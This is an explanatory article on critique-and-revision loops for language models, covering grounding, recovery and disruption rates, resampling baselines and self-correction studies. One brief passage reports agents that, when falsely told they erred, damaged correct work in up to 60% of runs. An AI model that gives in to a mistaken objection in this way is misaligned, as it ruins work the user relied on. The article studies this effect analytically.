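# Grounded and ungrounded critique in language-model pipelines: when feedback improves results

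## The parts of a critique loop and what grounding means

In a critique loop, one language model produces an output, a model comments on it, and a model rewrites it using the comments. The output can be a program, an essay, a set of slides or the answer to a question. A single model may fill every role under different prompts (the instructions it receives), or separate models may share the work. Developers build these loops because first attempts often contain mistakes that a review could catch. Whether the review catches them depends heavily on what information the commenting model has. It may have a test result or a list of requirements, or it may have only the output itself.

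The *generator* is the model that produces the first output. The *critic* comments on that output, and the *reviser* rewrites it using the comments. A *verifier* determines whether an output succeeds. It can be a test suite (a set of small programs that run the code and check its results), a proof checker, or a grader that applies a rubric (a written list of requirements).

### One pass through the loop

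Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the generator writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position len // 2. Python counts positions from zero, and // divides and rounds down, so in a list of odd length that element is the median. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the position is 2 and the function returns 3, but the median is 2.5, the mean of the two middle values.

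The critic receives the request and the code. It might write:

> Add a docstring, and make sure the function handles edge cases.

A docstring is a short description at the top of a Python function. A critic that can run the code might write instead:

> median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returned 3. The expected value is 2.5.

Next the reviser receives the request, the code and the comment. The failing call points directly to the fix, which is to average the two middle values for lists of even length. The remark about docstrings and edge cases gives much less guidance. In response, the reviser may add a description and a check for the empty list, on which the original function crashes, but the call on [1, 2, 3, 4] will still return 3. The verifier, perhaps a test suite that the user keeps, then runs on the new version, and the loop repeats until a version passes.

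Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, write the parts as functions. With x for the task, y for an output and c for a critique, one round is:

y₀ = G(x),  c₀ = C(x, y₀),  y₁ = R(x, y₀, c₀)

In this form, the critic's only inputs are the request and the code, so anything it writes about the median function has to come from those or from what the model learned in training.

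Working systems fill these roles differently. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model in every role and gives the reviser all earlier drafts with their feedback, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake. The reviser in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) receives only the question, the failed answer and the critique of it. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the critic reads a record of the attempt and its score and writes down a lesson. The generator then starts the task again with the last few lessons in memory, rather than editing the draft. Some systems skip the written comment and just have the model rewrite the draft, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls direct refinement.

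The loop also needs a stopping rule. Madaan and colleagues stop after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the critic's feedback contains a stop signal, and they return the last draft. Their critic therefore also serves as the verifier. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verifier that marks each attempt as pass or fail. The first pass ends the run, so the critic never comments on an output that the verifier accepts. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) returns the best-scoring version from any round, so a bad revision cannot lower the final score on that measure. A loop without a verifier has neither protection. Given a correct median function, its critic may still report a fault, and its reviser may still change the function in response.

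### Grounded and ungrounded critique

*Grounded critique* uses an *observation* or a stated *success criterion* in addition to the critic's own reading of the output. An observation is a recorded result of running, testing, looking up or interacting with the output, and a success criterion is a requirement by which someone will judge it. *Ungrounded critique* uses only the task and the output. In the notation above, grounding adds a third input to the critic, the evidence e, so that c = C(x, y, e). *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, with each new state of the loop depending on the previous state and on external evidence E. The loop is ungrounded when E is empty.

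Ungrounded critique can still be correct. A capable model that reads the median function may well correctly report the problem with even-length lists. But the reviser has no evidence beyond the comment itself, so it cannot easily tell a correct comment from a confident but mistaken one.

Li and Shi contrast a model's opinion with an instrument's observation, and they sort instruments by what they observe. A linter, a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns, inspects only the form of the code. A test suite reports the code's behaviour, a layout engine reports where each element of a page lands, and a search engine returns facts about the world. On their account, feedback helps with the faults an instrument can observe and no others. The median function shows how grounded checks can miss a bug. A linter reports nothing because the code is well formed, and a test on [1, 2, 2,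 3] passes because the function correctly returns 2 for that input.

They also classify a model looking at a screenshot of a web page as ungrounded, because the picture may crop out the defect and because the loop receives the model's reading of the picture rather than the picture itself. This is debatable. Under the broader definition above, a screenshot is an observation, though sometimes a poor one, and its usefulness depends on whether it captures the property that is broken.

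*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a critique more strictly, as a claim together with a witness. A witness is an object that lets a verifier check the claim by looking at a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a failing test. The call on [1, 2, 3, 4] fits the definition well, because anyone who knows what a median is can check it in seconds. A confirmed witness proves the answer wrong, but the answer may still be wrong if the search finds no witness.

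*Free-form critique* has no fixed rules on what it may raise, what evidence it needs or when the critic should stay silent. This is separate from grounding, because a critic with test results can still write free-form critique and may bury the failing call under remarks on variable names. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Opera* that such critique is often generic, such as "consider edge cases", which is close to the comment on the median function above. They instead give their critic an operational contract, a set of rules fixed in advance on when it may speak and what a complaint must show.

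### Observations and success criteria

The grounded comment on the median function contains two numbers. The 3 is an observation, the value the function returned when someone ran it. The 2.5 comes from a success criterion, that the median of an even-length list is the mean of the two middle values, and running the function can't produce it. Python's standard library has a function called median_high that is designed to return 3 for this list, so the same observation would count as a success under a different specification.

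An observation alone therefore rarely shows whether a program is correct, unless the program crashes or breaks a rule that everyone takes for granted. The reviser in *LYNX* (2026), a system that writes data-analysis programs, runs the repaired program and, once it runs without error, separately checks whether the result matches what the user wanted to know. The median function would run without error but fail the second check.

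Criteria can also ground a critique without any observation. A critic given the line "for an even number of elements, return the mean of the two middle values" can find the bug by reading the code. The line fixes the requirement, but applying it still depends on the model reading the code correctly. An LLM grader with a rubric has the same weakness.

Yen and colleagues vary these ingredients one at a time. After a failed attempt, their generator receives a bare pass/fail verdict, the raw diagnostics (error traces, failed test assertions, results for each rubric item), or comments from a critic, which has the grading rubric in some runs but not in others. A bare "fail" is also an observation, but it would show only that something is wrong with the median function, not what.

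Much of the practical difficulty is in getting the expected value. Sometimes the task supplies examples with their outputs, but *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found none that it could run for 4 tasks in HumanEval and 14 in QuixBugs, two collections of short programming problems. A model can write its own tests, as Shinn and colleagues have theirs do for programming tasks. Running them produces a real observation, but the expected value is still the model's opinion, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* warns that a generated test can encode a wrong expectation. A critic that believes the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2 instead of 2.5 would report a real mismatch and lead the reviser to a new wrong answer. The same paper also reports that a reviewing agent with command-line access usually ran its own rewrite of the program, which tests the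 rewrite but doesn't show whether the original had the fault the agent reported.

Researchers disagree about how much of this information a fair experiment may provide. Raw diagnostics can reveal expected outputs, and in the extreme case the critic has the correct answers. Kamoi and colleagues rule out loops that rely on correct answers as unrealistic, since a deployed system would not have them. Yen and colleagues defend the use of privileged information, because people who work with an agent often know what is wrong with its attempt and tell it. Both groups seem right about the cases they have in mind. A programmer usually has tests and can often state what the code should do, whereas a person who asks a factual question generally does not have the answer.

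### How usage varies

These are working definitions, and published work often defines the terms differently. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) pointed out that "self-correction" had no settled meaning, and introduced "intrinsic self-correction" for a model that revises without any outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues found that "self-correction" was still used for everything from a model that rereads its own answer to systems with search engines attached.

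The term "external feedback" is more misleading. Pan and colleagues include comments from other trained models under it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for feedback from a separate critique model and puts observations from the environment in another category. In this sense, a second model that reads the same code without test results or a rubric gives external feedback, but that feedback is still ungrounded. A reported success for "external feedback" may therefore not be evidence that grounding helps.

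Papers use "grounding" in different senses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses "externally grounded critique" for comments supported by tool output, but elsewhere uses grounding to mean defining a task through language. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), a model grounds its revisions in a model-written abstract description of the task, which would not count as grounding here. Li and Shi's definition is narrower than the one above. It centres on instruments, and they treat a rubric as a fallback when no exact instrument exists. Usage of "verifier" also varies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves the term for checks with soundness guarantees and calls a prompted model a judge, while Yen and colleagues let a language model serve as verifier when the benchmark requires one.

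### Origins and present use

The sequence of critique and revision goes back at least to 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *Constitutional AI* to make a model less harmful. They prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer to a harmful request, then to rewrite the answer. Each critique followed a principle drawn at random from a short written list, so the critic had stated criteria but no observations. The final rewrites became training data. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues turned the sequence into a general method that needs no training, and reported average gains of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The same year, Shinn and colleagues added memory between attempts, and Gou, Shao and colleagues added tools in *CRITIC*. In *CRITIC*, the model writes a search query or runs a program, the tool's output goes directly into the critique,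 and the reviser works from both. This improved results in question answering and mathematics.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that by 2026, almost every new system based its critique on an external signal, such as program execution or retrieved documents.

Critique loops are most visible in coding agents, which are models that edit and run software over many steps. Yen and colleagues call the cycle of proposal, feedback and revision "the dominant pattern of agent usage today". The critic can give feedback before the program is finished. In Mei and colleagues' system, it reviews the agent at regular intervals and whenever the agent repeats itself, hits an error or signals that it is done. Other loops produce slides, web pages and figures, and use a layout engine instead of a test suite for feedback.

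Critics also help make training data. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a critic reviews worked examples for coding agents and marks each step to keep, prune or revise. It prunes a step if re-running the recorded action does not reproduce the recorded observation. This applies a grounding rule to the training data. Mei and colleagues train a smaller model on runs that their critic guided. *Critique-GRPO* uses revised answers in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

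In some loops there is no reviser, and a person reads the critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) showed that human labelers find more flaws in an answer when they can see a model's critiques of it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic that received only a question and an answer (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. When Marro and colleagues' panel of judge models disagrees about a critique, a person rules on that one claim and its witness. The person does not have to certify the whole answer, which may be a proof too long or too hard for anyone to check in full.

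## The arithmetic of recoveries and disruptions

A critique loop can repair a bad output, and it can also spoil a good one. The overall success rate with and without the loop shows only the net result. To separate the two effects, pair the outcomes task by task, so that each task falls into one of four cells:

| | Fails with critique | Succeeds with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without critique | A | C (recoveries) |
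| Succeeds without critique | B (disruptions) | D |

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, define three rates from these counts. With N tasks in total:

- baseline failure rate: p = (A + C)/N
- recovery rate: r = C/(A + C)
- disruption rate: d = B/(B + D)

Without critique, B + D tasks succeed, and with critique C + D do. The D tasks cancel, so the success rate changes by (C − B)/N. Since C = N·p·r and B = N·(1 − p)·d,

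change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(r + d) > d, so the loop helps when

p > d/(r + d)

If few outputs fail to begin with, the loop has little to repair and a lot to break.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted these transitions for 29 models that revised their own answers without outside feedback. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers and overturned 159 of its 2,921 right ones, so r = 35.0% and d = 5.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points because only 10.7% of the first answers were wrong, below the 13.5% threshold at which revision breaks even. Llama-3.1-8B had the same recovery rate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a higher disruption rate of 19.1%. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points,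 because 83% of its first answers were wrong.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same accounting and states the condition as r > (1 − p)/p × d. The multiplier on d is 3 when 75% of outputs already succeed and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than about one in nineteen good outputs lowers the overall success rate even if it repairs every failure.

### Splitting the two rates

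Suppose the reviser changes an output only when the critic flags it. A recovery then happens when the critic flags a bad output and the revision fixes it. A disruption happens when the critic wrongly flags a good output and the revision breaks it.

r = flag rate × fix rate

d = false-alarm rate × breakage rate

Take a critic that flags 70% of bad outputs and raises false alarms on 20% of good ones, with a reviser that fixes half of the flagged bad outputs and breaks 30% of the wrongly flagged good ones. Then r = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, d = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the threshold is 0.06/0.41, or about 0.146. For 1,000 outputs:

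| | 20% fail at baseline | 10% fail at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Fixed | 70 | 35 |
| Good outputs | 800 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 160 | 180 |
| Broken | 48 | 54 |
| Net change | +22 (+2.2 points) | −19 (−1.9 points) |

At a 10% failure rate, this loop would still lose 0.4 points if the critic caught every bad output but kept its false-alarm rate. Halving the false alarms instead would turn the loss into a gain of 0.8 points. This is one reason to let a critic give no feedback, as Mei and colleagues' critic does after most of its reviews.

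The fix and breakage rates in the example are invented, but some experiments come close to measuring them. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models were told only whether their first answer was right or wrong. This feedback was always correct, so it flagged every error and raised no false alarms, but accuracy rose only 1.1 to 7.4 points above plain self-reflection. The signal was often too weak to overturn a confident wrong answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents falsely accused of a mistake damaged correct work in up to 60.06% of runs. Raising the example's breakage rate from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the threshold from 14.6% to 25.5%.

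The values of r and d also change with the model and the tasks. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. It classed 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation slips, which a second look can often catch, against 22% for DeepSeek. If that holds generally, a better generator lowers both p and r, and the right-hand column of the table is too optimistic. Reitich gave each of two models the other's worked solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong. With Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 and changed 10 to wrong. Reitich also found that rates pooled over easy and hard problems can mispredict results on a set with a different mix.

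If r and d stay constant over many rounds, the threshold d/(r + d) is also the failure rate that the loop approaches. Each round changes the failure rate from p to p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·d. In the example, a loop that starts at 20% failure improves towards 14.6%, and one that starts at 10% gets worse towards the same figure. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses this recursion and finds that both rates were nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A reliable verifier that ends the loop at the first success prevents the failure rate from rising.

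### Accurate warnings that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues, at the company Writer, tested whether a critic that predicts failure well also prevents it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from recorded agent runs, and labelled each run by whether it eventually succeeded. The resulting binary critic estimates the probability that the current run will fail, but gives no reason.

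The critic reached an AUROC of 0.936 on unseen tasks. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC does not measure how common failure is or how an agent responds to a warning, and the change in success depends on both.

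When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. *Rollback* undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. *Append* left the action in place and added a message saying that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The system could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Vasudev and colleagues tried each method with the critic's raw scores and with scores calibrated to correct overconfidence, for four conditions in all.

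Three agents worked on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a text simulation). The table shows average success rates, and its last column shows the lowest and highest rates among the four conditions.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
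| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no condition beat the agent working alone. MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 25.5 points on HotPotQA, largely because repeated interventions used up its steps, which raised the share of runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%.

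Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from an intervention in the first two steps, on a task that the agent alone solved at once. One question asked for the Cantonese slang term that means "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Alone, Qwen-3-8B answered "Gweilo" immediately. With the critic, it reconsidered its answer through three interventions and then returned Chinese characters instead of the term in English. In one run of 100 HotPotQA tasks, the critic led to 7 recoveries among 42 baseline failures and 11 disruptions among 58 successes. At those rates, recoveries would outnumber disruptions only if the baseline failure rate were above a threshold of about 53%, and it was 42%.

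The critic's accuracy made little difference. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic decided when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Setting the trigger threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9 did not bring success back to the baseline.

The critic helped on only one benchmark, ALFWorld, although its training data contained no ALFWorld runs. Qwen-3-8B gained 2.8 points with uncalibrated warnings. The gain was statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 4 points that an experiment of this size could reliably detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it as evidence only of the effect's direction.

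They had used a pilot on 50 tasks to predict a gain. They recommend running such a pilot with and without the critic to estimate p, r and d, and deploying the critic only if p exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. On ALFWorld, the pilot gave p ≈ 89%, r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, which puts the threshold at about 82%. The prediction was correct but easy, because with p and r at those values, even a critic that ruined every success would roughly break even. The pilot also had only about five baseline successes from which to estimate d. On the other benchmarks, the agreement between formula and outcome is not independent evidence, because rates taken from a set of runs always reproduce the net change in those runs.

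Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what perfect failure prediction would achieve by counting the effect of rollback only on HotPotQA tasks that failed without it. Success rates would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. With d at zero, the gain is p·r, so these upper bounds imply that the agent recovered in only 11% to 18% of the runs that would otherwise have failed.

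The experiment's results may not apply to other critique loops, because its critic was small and gave a warning without a diagnosis. In one variation, the agent wrote its own explanation of the suspected problem. This raised Qwen-3-8B from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1 from 36.7% to 24.7%. A failing test might well do better, because it adds an observation that the agent's own explanation lacks. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no more accurately, which Vasudev and colleagues attribute to the narrow training data. They did not test a frontier model as the critic.

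A later experiment supports their view that predicting failure is the wrong target. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen moment and then tried each option: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. The risk score could not distinguish these cases because it estimates what happens if the agent continues, not whether help would work. On 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over less often than one triggered by risk (35% against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

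### Resampling as the fair comparison

The fair comparison for a critique loop is *resampling*, which uses the same amount of compute on fresh, independent attempts. Extra attempts raise success even without critique, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that the critique was worth the extra model calls.

Revision is worthwhile only if it does better than starting again. In the worked example, the pipeline could keep the critic but replace each flagged output with a new one generated from the original request. This takes the same number of calls as critique and revision. If every task is equally hard, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the fix rate is 1 − p and the breakage rate is p. At 20% failure, r = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and d = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a gain of 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 from revision. At 10% failure, the gain is 4.5 points, compared with a loss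 of 1.9 from revision.

Real tasks are not equally hard, which weakens the case for resampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Iyengar (2026) points out in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that if all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Another attempt without feedback is close to useless on those problems, and a critique with new information can help most there.

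Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the comparison on 378 short Python problems with coding models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. After a failed first program, each condition allowed up to eight retries and stopped at the first program that passed the tests, so disruptions were impossible. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt. Retries that showed it the failed program and the test output raised this to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. Blind resampling reached 74.9% with about half the output tokens. A placebo that showed the failed program with only a notice that it was wrong also reached 68.8%, so the test details added nothing measurable.

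Verma attributes the shortfall to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. The shortfall shrank as first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters the methods were statistically tied. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested mostly larger models and found that repair from error messages matched or beat independent samples for three of the four models compared, and used fewer tokens. The two results are compatible if revision starts to help once a model is good enough to use an error message. Both studies used models well behind the late-2026 frontier, so their results may not hold for current systems.

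Results outside code repair also conflict. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that independent attempts outperform sequential ones in competition mathematics and coding, and suggests that models explore less after seeing their earlier answers. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) finds the opposite for Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Sequential refinement scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than majority voting over independent attempts at matched budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

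Researchers have asked for this baseline since at least 2023. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compared program repair with the same number of independent samples and found that repair was not always better, especially at small budgets. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) applied the test to debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a majority vote scored 88.2%. Yen and colleagues likewise compare their sequential runs with an equal number of independent attempts. Matching the number of attempts does not quite match the tokens or time used, because a critique takes tokens to write and read, and a sequential loop takes longer than attempts that run in parallel.

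### Choosing among finished attempts

Rollbacks and warnings change a run before anyone knows how it would have ended. Selection chooses one attempt to submit after all of them are complete, so it cannot disrupt a run in progress. A poor selector can still submit the wrong attempt, but the right one is left unchanged and a better selector could choose it.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that a perfect choice between two finished HotPotQA runs would add 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Each figure exceeds the maximum gain from perfectly targeted rollback, though a second full run can also take more compute than a few rollbacks. They recommend choosing between finished runs whenever d is larger than r. But perfect choice is a generous assumption. When two runs disagreed, their critic's scores identified the successful one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and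 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B, too few cases to draw a conclusion.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for an imperfect selector. Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random accepted answer, or none if the verifier rejects them all. For a single task on which attempts fail with probability p, let a = (1 − p)·t, the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s = a + p·f, the chance that it is accepted at all. With N independent attempts,

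probability of success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If the critic from the worked example serves as the verifier, then t = 0.8 and f = 0.3. At p = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.64/0.70, or 91%, however many attempts the system draws. Majority voting, which needs no verifier, can level off at a much lower accuracy. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produces at least one right answer for 98% of the MATH problems, but the majority answer is right for only about 43%.

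## Revision guided only by the model's own judgement

Many tasks have no test suite or rubric, so the critic has only the request and the draft. When the same model also writes and revises the draft, the loop is called *intrinsic self-correction*. The loop adds no information that the model lacked when it wrote the draft, so it is not obvious why the revision should be better. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* raises the same question of why a model that can correct its answer would not give the correct one at the start.

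### What a second pass could add

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, for example, asks for true/false values for a set of variables that make a formula true. Thirty variables allow about a billion combinations, but checking one only requires substituting its values into the formula. After guessing a combination, a model can check the formula piece by piece and find any part that fails. Checking can also be easier when an answer comes in separate parts. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a request for politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name with a separate, easier question.

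A second pass also spends more computation, which may catch slips. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use a simple model of this. A question has k possible answers, and the answer the model is heading for is right with probability λ. With probability h, a slip along the way replaces that answer with one of the others. A single attempt is then right with probability

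λ·(1 − h) + (1 − λ)·h/(k − 1)

With λ = 0.7, h = 0.2 and k = 4, accuracy is 0.58. A second pass that corrected every slip would raise it to 0.7. More rereading would not raise it further, because in the other 30% of cases the model would give a wrong answer even without a slip.

Bilal and colleagues argue that drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, since any sample can contain slips. But if the model tends toward the same answer each time and the slips are random, a majority vote over many samples also recovers that answer. Their argument explains why extra computation can help, but not why revision should be the best use of it.

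### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's checking is worth. They draw many answers from a generator f, have a verifier g score them, and keep the answers that score well. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting rise in quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J is the average score, for example the share of answers that are right. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are right, and when the model checks them it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 48 right and 12 wrong, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, however strict it is. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement,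 in this case 20/40, or one half.

The experiments used 128 sampled answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with pre-training compute for at least some ways of checking, and the smallest models gained little or nothing under most of them. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap of less than one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. Checking a factual answer is usually no easier than producing it, because both require knowing the fact.

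On 4 × 4 Sudoku, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues suggest that these models lacked the reasoning ability to carry out the check, which would mean that filtering doesn't always help on tasks that are easy to verify in principle.

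The gap applies to choosing among finished answers. It depends on how often the critic flags bad outputs and how often it wrongly flags good ones, but not on whether the reviser can fix what the critic flags. A model may recognise that a Sudoku grid is wrong and still be unable to complete it.

### Shared blind spots

The main argument against intrinsic self-correction is that the critic has the same knowledge as the generator and so tends to accept the same errors. Tayal and colleagues call this circularity, and add that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. In the account of slips above, errors caused by such gaps are the cases where the model is heading for a wrong answer from the start.

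In Madaan and colleagues' experiments with Self-Refine, ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of mathematics answers was that everything looked good, but about 25% of its first answers were wrong. It therefore objected to at most about a quarter of the wrong ones. Song and colleagues likewise found that when models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They gave 17 models the same set of about 3,800 answers, written by eight models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT series, of which 48.4% were right. When the models critiqued and corrected all of the answers, with worked examples in the prompt, average accuracy fell to 46.5%. When they corrected only the wrong answers, it rose to 55.1%. Failure to identify which answers were wrong therefore held back most of these models,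 all from 2024 or earlier.

Even with that help, GPT-3.5 repaired only about a quarter of the wrong answers. Its final accuracy was 61.2%, slightly below the 62.7% it scored when it answered the questions itself. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the wrong drafts.

But a model can sometimes recognise an error in an answer to a question that it couldn't answer itself, even though it draws on the same knowledge for both tasks. Lin and colleagues also compared the questions on which a model could answer, critique and correct successfully, and found that the three sets overlapped only partly. The overlap was larger for stronger models, which may be one reason why a stronger model's critique adds less to its first answer.

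### The early dispute

Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points from Self-Refine in 2023, but the gains differed greatly between tasks. With GPT-4, Self-Refine raised the score for dialogue responses from 25.4 to 74.6, and the score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment from 3.8 to 36.2. The mathematics score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. The other two main models gained 0 and 0.2 points on mathematics.

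The largest gains came mostly on tasks where people or GPT-4 judged which version they preferred. For dialogue, the scores before and after revision add up to 100 for every model, which suggests that they are shares of head-to-head comparisons won. The 49.2-point gain would then be the margin by which revised replies beat the originals, rather than an increase in the share of acceptable replies.

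Madaan and colleagues tested whether the content of the feedback mattered. In sentiment rewriting with ChatGPT, revision scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 without feedback. They also compared Self-Refine with four unrevised ChatGPT samples, and people preferred the refined output to all four. This makes it less likely that extra drafts alone explain the gains, although a full run of Self-Refine can take nine model calls. On mathematics, they attributed the lack of progress to the critic's failure to detect errors. Scores rose by more than 5 points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong.

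Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* examined that outside signal. Earlier studies that reported success on reasoning tasks had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, ending the loop as soon as the model was right. This prevents the model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Being asked to revise also reveals that the current answer is wrong, which eliminates an option on a multiple-choice question. The paper tested up to two rounds of revision with and without this signal on GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA. The table shows accuracy in percent.

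| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Correct answers decide when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the fourth column becomes a loss in the fifth. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per benchmark, and 100 for HotpotQA, so the smaller changes are uncertain. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B also lost accuracy, and three different feedback prompts did not reverse the result. On GSM8K, Llama-2 lost between 4.0 and 18.5 points in the first round, depending on the prompt. The paper attributes GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that often look relevant and to a review prompt that may push the model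 to pick another one.

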